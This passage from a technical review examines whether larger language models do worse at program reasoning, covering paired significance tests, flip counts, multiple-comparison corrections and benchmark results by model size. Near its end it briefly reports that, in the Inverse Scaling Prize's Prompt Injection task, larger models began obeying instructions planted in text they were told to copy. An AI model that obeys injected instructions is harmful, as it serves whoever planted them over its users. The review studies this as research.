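where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as one model's own standard error. By this rule, the standard error for the CRUXEval gap at pass@1 falls from 3.0 points to about 2.1. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

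Averaging several answers to each question further reduces noise. For a model that scores 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at about 11 points with neither pairing nor averaging, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. On CRUXEval, total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 because at 0.2 more of it came from the choice of questions.

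When each item is scored right or wrong, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores items that both models solve or both fail. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The invented table below shows why total scores can't replace item-level results. Each row compares a smaller and a larger model on 100 items.

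| Pair | Both solve | Only smaller | Only larger | Neither | Smaller's score | Larger's score | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| C | 44 | 10 | 0 | 46 | 54 | 44 | 0.002 |
| D | 24 | 30 | 20 | 26 | 54 | 44 | 0.20 |

In pairs A and B, the two models have equal scores, but they disagree on 4 items in A and 50 in B. In pairs C and D, the smaller model scores 10 points higher. Every disagreement in C favours the smaller model, which would be very unlikely by chance, while the disagreements in D split 30 to 20, which would not be unusual by chance. An unpaired test can't distinguish C from D and gives a p-value of about 0.16 for both.

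Both of DexBench's reversals between the two Qwen models would be significant however the models' successes overlapped, which the published totals don't show. McNemar's test would be weakest if the models never solved the same item. At pass@5 on CRUXEval, the 32B model solved 170 items and the 72B model 117, so even in that case the p-value would be about 0.002. On HumanEval, where the totals were 31 and 12, it would be about 0.005.

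With a single try on CRUXEval, the 32B model solved 54 items and the 72B model solved 42. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.26, depending on how many items both models solved. It falls below 0.05 only if the 32B model also solved at least 33 of the 72B model's 42 items, which only item-level results can show. On PythonSaga the overlap is certain to be zero, because the 32B model solved three items and the 72B model solved none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. No two-sided McNemar test can reach 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favor the same model.

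### Flip counts

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, applied item-level comparison to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave 29,386 questions to each of 19 open models from four families, then compared every pair of siblings on each category of question. For each pair they counted:

- FlipInv, the questions that only the smaller model answered correctly;
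- FlipNorm, the questions that only the larger model answered correctly;
- Net, which is FlipInv minus FlipNorm.

These are the two disagreement columns in the invented table, and McNemar's test uses the same counts. Saxena and colleagues counted a category as inverse scaling, their term for the smaller sibling doing better, when Net was at least 5 and the category had at least 20 questions. This criterion is loose, since a Net of 5 is a gap of 25 percentage points on 20 questions but less than half a percentage point on 1,109.

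Real models with similar scores can differ on many questions. On 400 questions about artworks, the 1B and 2B models in the InternVL3.5 family scored about a point apart but differed on 103 questions, with 54 answered correctly only by the 1B model and 49 only by the 2B model. Equally able models disagree by chance whenever they sample their answers, so these counts don't show that each model knows 50 or so things the other doesn't. A statistical model that Wang fitted to many tests implies that two models that both score 50% will disagree on about a quarter of the items.

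Saxena and colleagues removed deliberate randomness by always taking the most likely token, but some randomness remained. When they reran six of their strongest cases on different hardware with nothing else changed, Net moved by up to 11, so a Net of 5 from one run is weak evidence. Flips can also come from a model's tendency to pick the option in a particular position. On 133 two-option questions about which way a camera moved, the InternVL 1B and 2B models gave different answers to 116, as might happen if one usually chose the first option and the other the second.

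When a category has few questions, scores can vary widely between model sizes by chance. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, from smallest to largest. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes have different strengths, but each question is worth 3.4 percentage points. On the same benchmark's larger set of 364 questions on this subject, no smaller InternVL model beat a larger one by the required 5 questions, so the largest model's low score on the 29 questions looks like chance.

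### Counting the comparisons

A family with seven sizes, such as Qwen2.5, has 21 pairs to compare on each test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 0.05 level. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Among six real models of about 7B parameters, tested on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 did after it.

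Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding as well as Bonferroni does, but it is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until a result is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false findings among those reported. It suits a broad search for reversals, while Bonferroni or Holm suits a claim about one particular pair.

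The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst searched, as *evalci* does by default. Saxena and colleagues found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons. Of these, 133 were significant with no correction, 54 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 375 reversals, and only 16 after a correction for all 10,434 comparisons. Under that last correction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. Reversals between siblings do occur on these benchmarks, but they are rare compared with cases where the larger model does better.

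The correction DexBench needs for multiple comparisons depends on which tests count as part of the search for a reversal. Its nine open models form 36 pairs, and comparing their joint scores on three sources of programs at two values of k makes 216 tests. Multiplied by 216, the p-value for the Qwen2.5 gap at pass@5 is still about 0.004 on CRUXEval but about 0.4 on HumanEval. That correction seems too strict for HumanEval, because once the CRUXEval programs have singled out this pair, the HumanEval programs serve as a second test of a specific claim. Counting only the Qwen2.5 pair gives six tests, and the HumanEval result then remains significant at pass@5, with a p-value of about 0.01, but not at pass@1.

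### How the scoring rule changes the gap

Even when a gap in scores is significant, exact-match scoring can make it much larger or smaller than the difference in underlying ability. Suppose a model classifies each line of a 30-line program as executed or not, with the same chance of being right on every line. A model that is right on 98% of lines gets the whole list right 55% of the time, and one that is right on 96% does so 29% of the time, so a 2-point difference in per-line accuracy becomes a gap of about 25 points in the score. Two models that are right on 80% and 70% of lines both score close to zero, which hides the 10-point difference between them.

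Extra tries favour a model that varies its answers, so a reversal that appears only at pass@5 could mean that the larger model repeats the same answers more often, without being worse on a typical try. Extra tries can also shrink a gap. If one model has a 50% chance of getting each item right on each try and another has a 70% chance, they are 20 points apart at pass@1 but only about 3 at pass@5.

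DexBench's joint score at pass@5 is more lenient than it may sound, because it counts forward and backward successes from different tries. A model with a 30% chance of getting each task right has a 9% chance of getting both right on one try. In five tries, it has a 38% chance of getting both right on the same try, but a 69% chance of getting each right at least once.

For these reasons, the forward and backward tasks should be tested separately, which makes the DexBench result much clearer. With a single try at the backward task, the 32B model leads by 16.4 points on CRUXEval, or about four standard errors, and by 23 points on HumanEval, or more than three standard errors. The backward reversal is therefore clear without extra tries. It is mostly not visible in the joint pass@1 score on CRUXEval, because both models fail the forward task on about two thirds of the items, and those items fail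 the joint test regardless of the backward result. Less varied answers may have widened the gap at pass@5, but they can't fully explain it.

### Peaks that come from pooling families

Averaging scores by size class can produce a peak that no model family has. For example, if family A is strong but has no large model, while family B is weak and comes in all three sizes, the average can fall at the large size because it includes only family B.

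| Size class | Family A | Family B | Average of available models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Large | none | 35 | 35 |

Both families improve at every step, but the average falls from the middle size class to the large one because the strong family has no large models. A single curve fitted to all the models would have the same problem. DexBench's size classes could have it too, because the Mistral models appear only in the middle class.

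The remedy is to compare siblings first and then count how many families show the same pattern. Saxena and colleagues found 13 categories of question in which a smaller sibling outperformed a larger one in at least three of their four families. But siblings can differ in more than size. In 104 of the 375 cases, the two models used different types of image encoder, the component that turns a picture into input for the language model. The count also depends on how size is defined. When they kept only pairs in which the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, the number of cases fell from 375 to 239. Many of the excluded cases involved a mixture-of-experts model that had more total parameters than its sibling but used fewer per token.

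## Results by model size on other code-reasoning benchmarks

On most other program-reasoning benchmarks, larger models score higher than smaller models in the same family. On one execution-tracing test, Qwen2.5-72B beats Qwen2.5-32B, although the 32B model scores higher on DexBench. In some families, scores level off among the largest models, and in a few the largest model scores lower than the next largest, but most of these drops come from tests with only 50 or 100 items.

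### Predicting outputs and inputs

CRUXEval scores rise with model size in all six series that Gu and colleagues tested at more than one size: two versions of Code Llama (from 7B to 34B), two of DeepSeek Coder, StarCoder-Base and WizardCoder. These give 16 comparisons between one size and the next, counting input and output prediction separately. The larger model scores higher in every comparison, whether the models get one try or five. Some of the gains are within the noise, such as StarCoder-Base's 1.6 points on input prediction between 7B and 15.5B. But 16 rises out of 16 would be hard to get by chance, even though all the models were tested on the same 800 functions.

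Input prediction is the CRUXEval task most like DexBench's backward task, because both require the model to supply an input. Larger models show no weakness at it on CRUXEval. In five of the six sets, moving from the smallest model to the largest adds more points to input prediction than to output prediction. For example, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder gains 10.8 points on input prediction and 3.0 on output prediction between its 6.7B and 33B versions. However, none of these models has more than 34B parameters. Gu and colleagues also found little or no correlation between how hard a function is for one task and how hard it is for the other, so a model family could in principle improve at one task and not the other.

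In *CodeGlance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the code-specialised branch of Qwen2.5, on the same 800 functions. When asked for the output directly, the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B models scored 21.5%, 46.2%, 58.4% and 65.3%, a threefold gain from smallest to largest. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the gain was only 1.7-fold, from 46.1% to 77.9%. Between 14B and 32B, the score rose by 6.9 points without the examples, which is nearly three standard errors, and by 3.1 points with them, which could be chance.

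### Following a program as it runs

In REval's four tasks, a model predicts whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program returns. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built 3,152 such problems from HumanEval and a collection of Python classes. The average score over the four tasks rises from 38.5% to 43.1% to 51.0% for the instruction-tuned Code Llama models at 7B, 13B and 34B. For StarCoder2 at 3B, 7B and 15B, it rises from 37.3% to 39.6% to 50.5%. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models in a family generally do better. The models they tested are old, but their conclusion fits the CRUXEval results by model size.

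Gains vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. From 13B to 34B, Code Llama gains about 15 points each on predicting variable values and the next line, but only 1.4 on outputs and 0.5 on whether a line runs. Predicting whether a line runs is a single-line version of DexBench's forward task, and both models score about 61% on it, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On predicting the next line, StarCoder2 scores 6.5% at 3B, 5.0% at 7B and 28.0% at 15B. Without the 15B model, its accuracy on this task would have appeared to fall slightly with size.

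*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison for DexBench because it tested the same two Qwen2.5 sizes. In its benchmark, L0-Bench, the model must write out the whole execution of computer-generated Python functions with very simple operations. Each step of the trace gives a line number and, if a variable changed, its new value. For the list-adding function from the first section, run on `[3, 4]`, the trace would begin with line 2 and `total = 0`, then line 3 and `n = 3`, then line 4 alone. One wrong step fails the whole trace. The 2,000 test items are split into four groups, whose traces average 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps.

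Sun and colleagues ran each of these models 31 times per item, with different worked examples each time, and averaged the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored 11.3% at 7B, 23.7% at 14B, 50.4% at 32B and 55.2% at 72B. The 72B model's 4.8-point lead over the 32B model is about three standard errors, even without pairing the items. It also averaged 94 steps before its first mistake, compared with 88 for the 32B model.

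This lead nearly disappears when all 31 runs are considered together. The 32B model produces at least one correct trace for 90.0% of items and the 72B model for 89.9%. If the most common trace counts as the answer, the scores are 66.0% and 66.9%. The larger model is therefore more reliable on a typical run but does not solve more items given many tries. The two models were also almost tied after five tries on DexBench's forward task. The results on tracing are thus similar across the two benchmarks, but L0-Bench cannot test the backward result because it has no task in which the model supplies an input.

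L0-Bench also includes one of the few comparisons within a model family that go far beyond 72B. Llama-3.1 scores 6.5% at 8B, 42.4% at 70B and 63.0% at 405B, with no sign of a peak.

However, pooling different model families would make scores appear to fall at larger sizes. Sun and colleagues tested several distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The Qwen versions score 56.8% at 14B and 80.4% at 32B, while the Llama version scores 62.0% at 70B. A chart of these scores by size would show a steep fall after 32B, but the 70B model is based on Llama rather than Qwen. The steep rise from 7B to 14B would also be misleading, because the 7B version scores just 3.8% as a result of often reaching the length limit before it finishes reasoning.

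### Familiar and unfamiliar libraries

Much real code calls libraries whose workings the reader can't see. On 1,019 problems that use common data-science libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, Wang and colleagues report scores of 37.5%, 49.9%, 62.0% and 66.2% for the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5-Coder models. On 50 problems that use Torchdata, a newer library, the scores are 45.0%, 65.0%, 68.0% and 68.5%, with almost no gain from 14B to 32B.

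The largest gain with model size is on problems with function names that the models cannot have seen. Wang and colleagues used an existing set of 50 problems in which invented names replace those of the Pandas and NumPy functions, so that `pandas.iterrows` becomes `monkey.traversal`. The programs still do the same thing, but the model has to guess what each function does from its new name and the surrounding code. The 3B model scores 6.0% and the 32B model 64.0%, a 10.7-fold gain. On the original versions, they score 15.0% and 67.0%, so renaming reduces the 3B model's score by more than half but barely changes the 32B model's.

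The 32B model scores between 64.0% and 68.5% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main tests, at least partly because it is asked for an answer without any reasoning. Worked examples raise its CRUXEval score to 77.9%, so the researchers seem wrong to suggest that code reasoning has a shared ceiling at around 65%.

Worked examples also produce the only reversals between the 14B and 32B models at pass@1. The 14B model leads 71.0% to 61.0% on the renamed problems and 77.5% to 74.0% on the originals. The 10-point gap amounts to five problems out of 50 and has a standard error of about 9 points. When the models get three tries, the 32B model leads on both sets. Wang and colleagues report 15 comparisons of these two models at pass@1 across all their tests and prompts, and the 32B model leads in the other 13. The two reversals, both on small samples, are weak evidence of a real decline from 14B to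 32B.

With three tries and a direct question, the 7B model beats the 14B by 57.5% to 50.0% on the renamed problems and by 76.5% to 68.0% on Torchdata, where it also beats the 32B model's 71.5%. This is probably because the 14B model's answers hardly vary. On all five sets of problems, three tries raise its score by at most one point, but raise the 7B model's by more than 10. When each model gets one try, the 14B beats the 7B on every set. Repeated answers can thus change how models in the same family rank, and they may also explain part of the 72B model's deficit on DexBench.

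### Algorithmic problems without a program

The clearest case of scores levelling off at the largest model sizes comes from a related skill, working through algorithms. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated fresh problems for 44 tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. The Easy tasks include arithmetic and counting, the Medium ones involve continuing number sequences, and the Hard ones include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The models have no program to read, but they must carry out a procedure accurately.

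Averaged over the three levels, Qwen3 scores 28.2% at 0.6B, 45.8% at 1.7B, 58.6% at 4B, 59.8% at 8B, 66.3% at 14B and 68.1% at 32B. Srivastava and colleagues cite the gain of only 1.79 points from 14B to 32B as evidence of diminishing returns, but one small gain is not enough to establish a plateau. The gain from 4B to 8B was even smaller, at 1.16 points, and scores then rose 6.49 points from 8B to 14B. The 14B and 32B models also had different post-training, which makes the gain between them harder to interpret.

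The average also combines gains on the Medium and Hard tasks with a loss on the Easy ones. From 14B to 32B, Qwen3 gains 6.9 points on Medium and 0.9 on Hard but drops from 86.8% to 84.4% on Easy. Formatting may explain the loss. On the Easy tasks, the 14B model put its answer in a permitted format 99.3% of the time, and the 32B model did so only 93.1% of the time. If answers in the wrong format earned nothing, the 32B model got 90.7% of its properly formatted answers right, compared with 87.4% for the 14B model.

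Qwen2.5 shows no such slowdown. Its average rises from 48.1% at 32B to 53.4% at 72B, about as much as it gained between 7B and 14B. The 72B model beats the 32B model by 7.4 points on the Easy tasks, 1.4 on the Medium and 7.0 on the Hard. Many of the Hard tasks require finding values that satisfy several conditions at once, which is roughly the same problem as finding an input that reaches a chosen branch. The 72B model's lead on the Hard tasks is some evidence against a general weakness at this kind of search, although solving a Sudoku is very different from reading Python.

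Mixing model variants could easily have hidden this lead, because the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B scores 12.6% on the Hard tasks, lower than the ordinary 14B model at 22.6%.

### Questions about whole codebases

Two studies seem to show larger models doing worse. Both use questions about large codebases, and their scores depend on much more than working out what a program does.

*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests models on 9,072 software-generated multiple-choice questions about 12 Python projects. Each question links two or three pieces of code, such as a function's definition and a place that calls it. Llama-3.3-70B scores highest at 74.4%, Google's Gemma 3 4B gets about 72%, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671B parameters in total, gets 61.0%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that R1's score may reflect a scaling plateau, perhaps because mixture-of-experts models like R1 spread knowledge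 across their experts.

These scores do not isolate the effect of size, because the comparison includes no smaller version of R1, and R1 differs from the dense Llama and Gemma models in family, architecture and training as well as size. Training for long reasoning may matter more than size. In the same study, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B scores 7.6 points below the ordinary instruction-tuned version. R1 does not have trouble following programs in general, since it scores 91.5% on L0-Bench, more than twice Llama-3.1-70B's score.

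Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, generated the questions and the right and wrong answers. It also scores about 66% on the test, ahead of R1. Elkoussy and Perez corrected 66 answers where at least 11 of 12 models agreed on a different choice. This fixes blatant mistakes, but when only the strongest models choose the right answer, the wrong one stays in the key and lowers their scores.

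The other study, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr, 2026), does compare models of different sizes within the same family. It describes an assistant that answers questions about IPPL, a C++ library for physics simulations. For each question, the assistant finds relevant code and explanations and passes them to a language model. GPT-5.5 then marks the answer as right (1 point), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). On 100 questions, Qwen2.5-Coder averages 0.720 at 7B, 0.685 at 14B and 0.665 at 32B, so the smallest model scores 0.055 higher than the largest.

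The standard error of that gap is also about 0.055, so chance alone could easily produce it. Much of the gap comes from partial credit, since the three models gave 59, 60 and 55 fully correct answers. The other families show no clearer trend with size. Qwen3.5 falls from 0.795 at 9B to 0.765 at 32B, while Google's Gemma 4 rises from 0.675 at 12B to 0.710 at 31B.

The 7B model also had help from larger models. Nobile and colleagues had the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder write explanations of the code for the assistant's index, and the 7B model read those explanations when it answered. When they instead used the search method of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the prepared index, the 32B model scored 0.560 and the 7B scored 0.520. That gap is within the noise too, but it means the smaller model did not consistently beat the larger one.

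Many of the questions also have little to do with program reasoning, such as where a function is defined, what a file is for or how to install the library. Only 21 of the 100 are in the algorithm and data-flow categories, which come closest to covering what the code does when it runs.

### Writing code

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, compared two mixture-of-experts models from the same family, one of them far larger than 32B. Qwen3-Coder 30B uses 3B parameters per token, and Qwen3-Coder 480B uses 35B. The study tested code generation, which is a different task from program reasoning.

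On six Python benchmarks, the average score rises from 56.9% to 60.0% when the models write code directly. The change ranges from 8.2 points on MBPP, a set of beginners' exercises, to exactly zero on BigCodeBench, a set of complex tasks with many library calls. Jin and colleagues also tested 12 programming languages under five ways of prompting, for a total of 60 comparisons. The 480B model scores higher in 38, ties in 8 and scores lower in 14.

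Five of those 14 falls are in C#, where the larger model does worse under every prompt. With direct prompting, the score falls from 73.8% for the smaller model to 61.3% for the larger one. The scores move in steps of 1.25 points, which implies 80 problems per language, so the difference is 10 problems. The five results are not independent, because they come from the same problems. Still, a fall under every prompt deserves a closer look than a fall under just one. It could have a simple cause, such as a compilation error that the larger model keeps making.

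Jin and colleagues also compared models from the same family problem by problem, giving both models the same structured plan in their prompts. They used this pair, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. When only one model of a pair succeeded, it was the smaller one about 33% of the time, even though the larger one was usually better overall.

### The ladders side by side

The table sorts the ladders by the change between their two largest models. It leaves out SWE-QA's cross-family comparison and the code-writing results. Scores are percentages from single attempts unless otherwise marked.

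| Last step | Test | Family and sizes | Scores | Change | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | REval, average | Code Llama Instruct 7B, 13B, 34B | 38.5, 43.1, 51.0 | +7.9 | 3,152 |
| Rise | REval, average | StarCoder2 3B, 7B, 15B | 37.3, 39.6, 50.5 | +10.9 | 3,152 |
| Rise | CRUXEval, input | Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | 36.6, 39.0, 46.5 | +7.5 | 800 |
| Rise | CRUXEval, output | Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | 36.4, 38.4, 41.1 | +2.7 | 800 |
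| Rise | CRUXEval, output | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 21.5, 46.2, 58.4, 65.3 | +6.9 | 800 |
| Rise | Data-science libraries | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 37.5, 49.9, 62.0, 66.2 | +4.2 | 1,019 |
| Rise | Renamed functions | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 6.0, 40.5, 49.5, 64.0 | +14.5 | 50 |
| Rise | L0-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 11.3, 23.7, 50.4, 55.2 | +4.8 | 2,000 |
| Rise | L0-Bench | Llama-3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | 6.5, 42.4, 63.0 | +20.6 | 2,000 |
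| Rise | BeyondBench, average | Qwen2.5 14B, 32B, 72B | 41.3, 48.1, 53.4 | +5.3 | 1,000 or more per task |
| Rise | IPPL questions | Gemma 4 12B, 31B | 67.5, 71.0 | +3.5 | 100 |
| Plateau | BeyondBench, average | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 59.8, 66.3, 68.1 | +1.8 | 1,000 or more per task |
| Plateau | Torchdata | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 45.0, 65.0, 68.0, 68.5 | +0.5 | 50 |
| Plateau | L0-Bench, best of 31 runs | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 44.1, 73.7, 90.0, 89.9 | −0.1 | 2,000 |
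| Reversal | IPPL questions | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 14B, 32B | 72.0, 68.5, 66.5 | −2.0 | 100 |
| Reversal | BeyondBench, Easy | Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 82.4, 86.8, 84.4 | −2.4 | 1,000 per task |
| Reversal | IPPL questions | Qwen3.5 9B, 32B | 79.5, 76.5 | −3.0 | 100 |
| Reversal | Familiar functions, worked examples | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 34.0, 54.5, 77.5, 74.0 | −3.5 | 50 |
| Reversal | Renamed functions, worked examples | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 26.0, 43.5, 71.0, 61.0 | −10.0 | 50 |

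Of the factors in the table, sample size best separates the rises from the reversals. Four of the five reversals come from tests with 50 or 100 items, and all four are smaller than two standard errors. On program-reading tests with 800 or more items, no ladder's single-try score falls at the last step. The fifth reversal, which has a large sample, is on BeyondBench's Easy tasks, where the models read no program and the larger model made more formatting errors.

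All five reversals occur at or below 32B, and the single-try ladders that go past 32B keep rising. This evidence is thin because few studies compare models of about 32B with larger ones. The ladders in REval, CRUXEval, CodeGlance and the IPPL study end at 31B to 34B or earlier. Among the program-reading tests in the table, only L0-Bench goes further, with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1.

The type of task may matter more, but these studies can't show whether it does. DexBench's large, statistically clear reversal occurs between 32B and 72B, on a task in which the model must supply an input. The CRUXEval input-prediction results cover that type of task only up to 34B, and L0-Bench compares 32B with 72B only on tracing, so neither directly replicates or contradicts the DexBench result. Running CRUXEval's input prediction on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 would test it directly and take little work, since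 the 800 functions and the grading code already exist.

### How much room is left at the top

The short programs in CRUXEval no longer separate the strongest models well. In early 2024, Gu and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 75% on input prediction and 81% on output prediction. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model far from the current frontier, has since come within about three points of that output score in Wang and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached 95% in DexBench's joint test on CRUXEval programs. Newer models have probably closed much of the remaining gap. When two models from the same family both score in the high nineties, their scores can show almost no difference in ability, whichever is better.

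Longer executions make the task harder again. On L0-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scores 95.1%, OpenAI's o1 scores 92.0% and QwQ-32B scores 86.6%. QwQ's score falls from above 95% on the shortest traces to 82% on the longest, even though each step is simple. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores understate what current models can do, but Sun and colleagues can generate longer programs as models improve.

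BeyondBench shows that models from the same family score close together near the top. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, but their names imply an order. They score 97.3%, 96.1% and 96.1% on the Easy tasks, and 71.7%, 69.3% and 69.8% on the Hard tasks, where nano is marginally ahead of mini. Srivastava and colleagues tested these closed models on only 100 problems per task instead of 1,000, so that half-point difference could easily reverse in a second run.

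## Experiments with misleading or altered programs

One possible cause of a reversal is that larger models learn more about how programs usually behave and rely more on that knowledge, which could mislead them when a program behaves differently. Researchers test this by altering programs or adding misleading text to them, then comparing scores before and after.

The drop in a model's score from the original programs to the altered ones measures robustness, which is different from ability. A model that falls from 90% to 70% is less robust than one that falls from 50% to 45%, but it is still better at the altered programs. A larger model scores below a smaller one from the same family on the altered programs only if its extra drop is bigger than its original lead.

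### Exchanging two built-in names

In an early experiment of this kind, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave models Python prompts like this one:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. The first line swaps the two names, so the correct completion of the function is `len(print(x))` rather than the usual `print(len(x))`.

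Miceli-Barone and colleagues made 1,000 such prompts from real functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. They didn't ask the models to write anything. For each prompt they took the probability that a model gave to the right and the wrong function body, and calculated a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{P_{\text{right}}}{P_{\text{right}} + P_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A model that assigns the two bodies equal probability has a loss of 0.69, and a higher loss means that it assigns more probability to the wrong one. The table gives the correlation between model size and loss (both on log scales), so a positive number means that larger models tended to do worse.

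| Family | Correlation | Trend in loss as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | Rises at every step |
| OPT (Meta) | 0.94 | Rises unevenly |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 0.94 | Rises unevenly |
| CodeGen, several languages (Salesforce) | 0.46 | Mostly flat |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | 0.10 | Mostly flat |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 0.01 | No clear trend |
| Codex (OpenAI) | −1.00 | Falls, but only two models |

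The Codex result is weak evidence of a trend because it has only two data points. The text models show inverse scaling but the code models mostly don't, so the effect depends on training as well as size. More Python training doesn't solve the problem, since the CodeGen models that received it did worse than the models they came from.

Every model in the table gave the wrong body a higher probability than the right one on every prompt, so accuracy was 0% at all sizes. The wrong body's share of the probability grew with model size. If the right body's share falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but accuracy doesn't change. A benchmark that only counts right answers, as DexBench does, would have shown no trend.

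Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions of each program to four chat models, all now old, and asked which was correct. The two Anthropic models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, with the larger one doing better, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time.

### Strong expectations in the Inverse Scaling Prize

The identifier swap used the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest described in the first section, but is not one of its 11 winning tasks. Four of the winners test much the same idea. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on those four to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models seem to give more weight to what they learned in pretraining and less to the prompt.

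The task most similar to the identifier swap is Redefine. One of its prompts redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that ignores the redefinition answers 3. In every family tested, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest. Memo Trap, another Inverse Scaling Prize winner, asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy", but a model may write the familiar ending, "fonder", instead. Accuracy fell with size on both tasks, whereas on the identifier swap it was already too low to fall further.

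Most of the contest's inverse scaling trends did not continue in the larger PaLM models that Wei and colleagues tested. On six tasks, including Memo Trap, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, though on several of these the 540B model did no better than the 1B model. Performance on Redefine kept falling with model size, but a single worked example in the prompt flattened the trend.

Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor and so get the real task wrong, and large models learn to ignore the distractor. This would make performance fall and then rise with model size, but on DexBench it rises and then falls. To produce that shape, models would have to start doing the distractor only after they had learned the real task. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that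 this happened in Prompt Injection, the contest's inverted-U task. Models first learned to copy or capitalise sentences as told, and larger ones then began to obey instructions planted in those sentences. Nobody has identified a distractor of this kind in DexBench.

### Answering for the original program

The identifier swap tests code completion. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) instead tested output prediction on programs with one operator, keyword or number replaced. They kept only altered programs that ran without error and gave a different output from the original.

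In the list-adding function from the first section, such a change might turn `n < 0` into `n <= 0`. On the input `[3, 0, 4]`, the original returns 7, but the mutant restarts its sum at the zero and returns 4. A model that answers 7 for the mutant has given the original program's output, which Yang and colleagues call reversion. They exclude true-or-false outputs from this measure because any wrong answer on those would count as reversion.

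The researchers used three kinds of program: common list functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o; solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming-contest site; and list programs that a script assembled at random, which no model is likely to have seen. They split the LeetCode problems into those from before the models' training data ended and those from after. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent.

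| Programs | Measure | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common list functions | Correct on originals | 94.1 | 97.1 | 99.6 |
| | Correct on mutants | 58.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| | Reversion on mutants | 29.7 | 22.4 | 26.1 |
| LeetCode, older problems | Correct on originals | 59.7 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| | Correct on mutants | 48.9 | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| | Reversion on mutants | 14.0 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| LeetCode, newer problems | Correct on originals | 51.4 | 67.9 | 75.8 |
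| | Correct on mutants | 50.8 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| | Reversion on mutants | 12.4 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Random list programs | Correct on originals | 61.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| | Correct on mutants | 58.1 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| | Reversion on mutants | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

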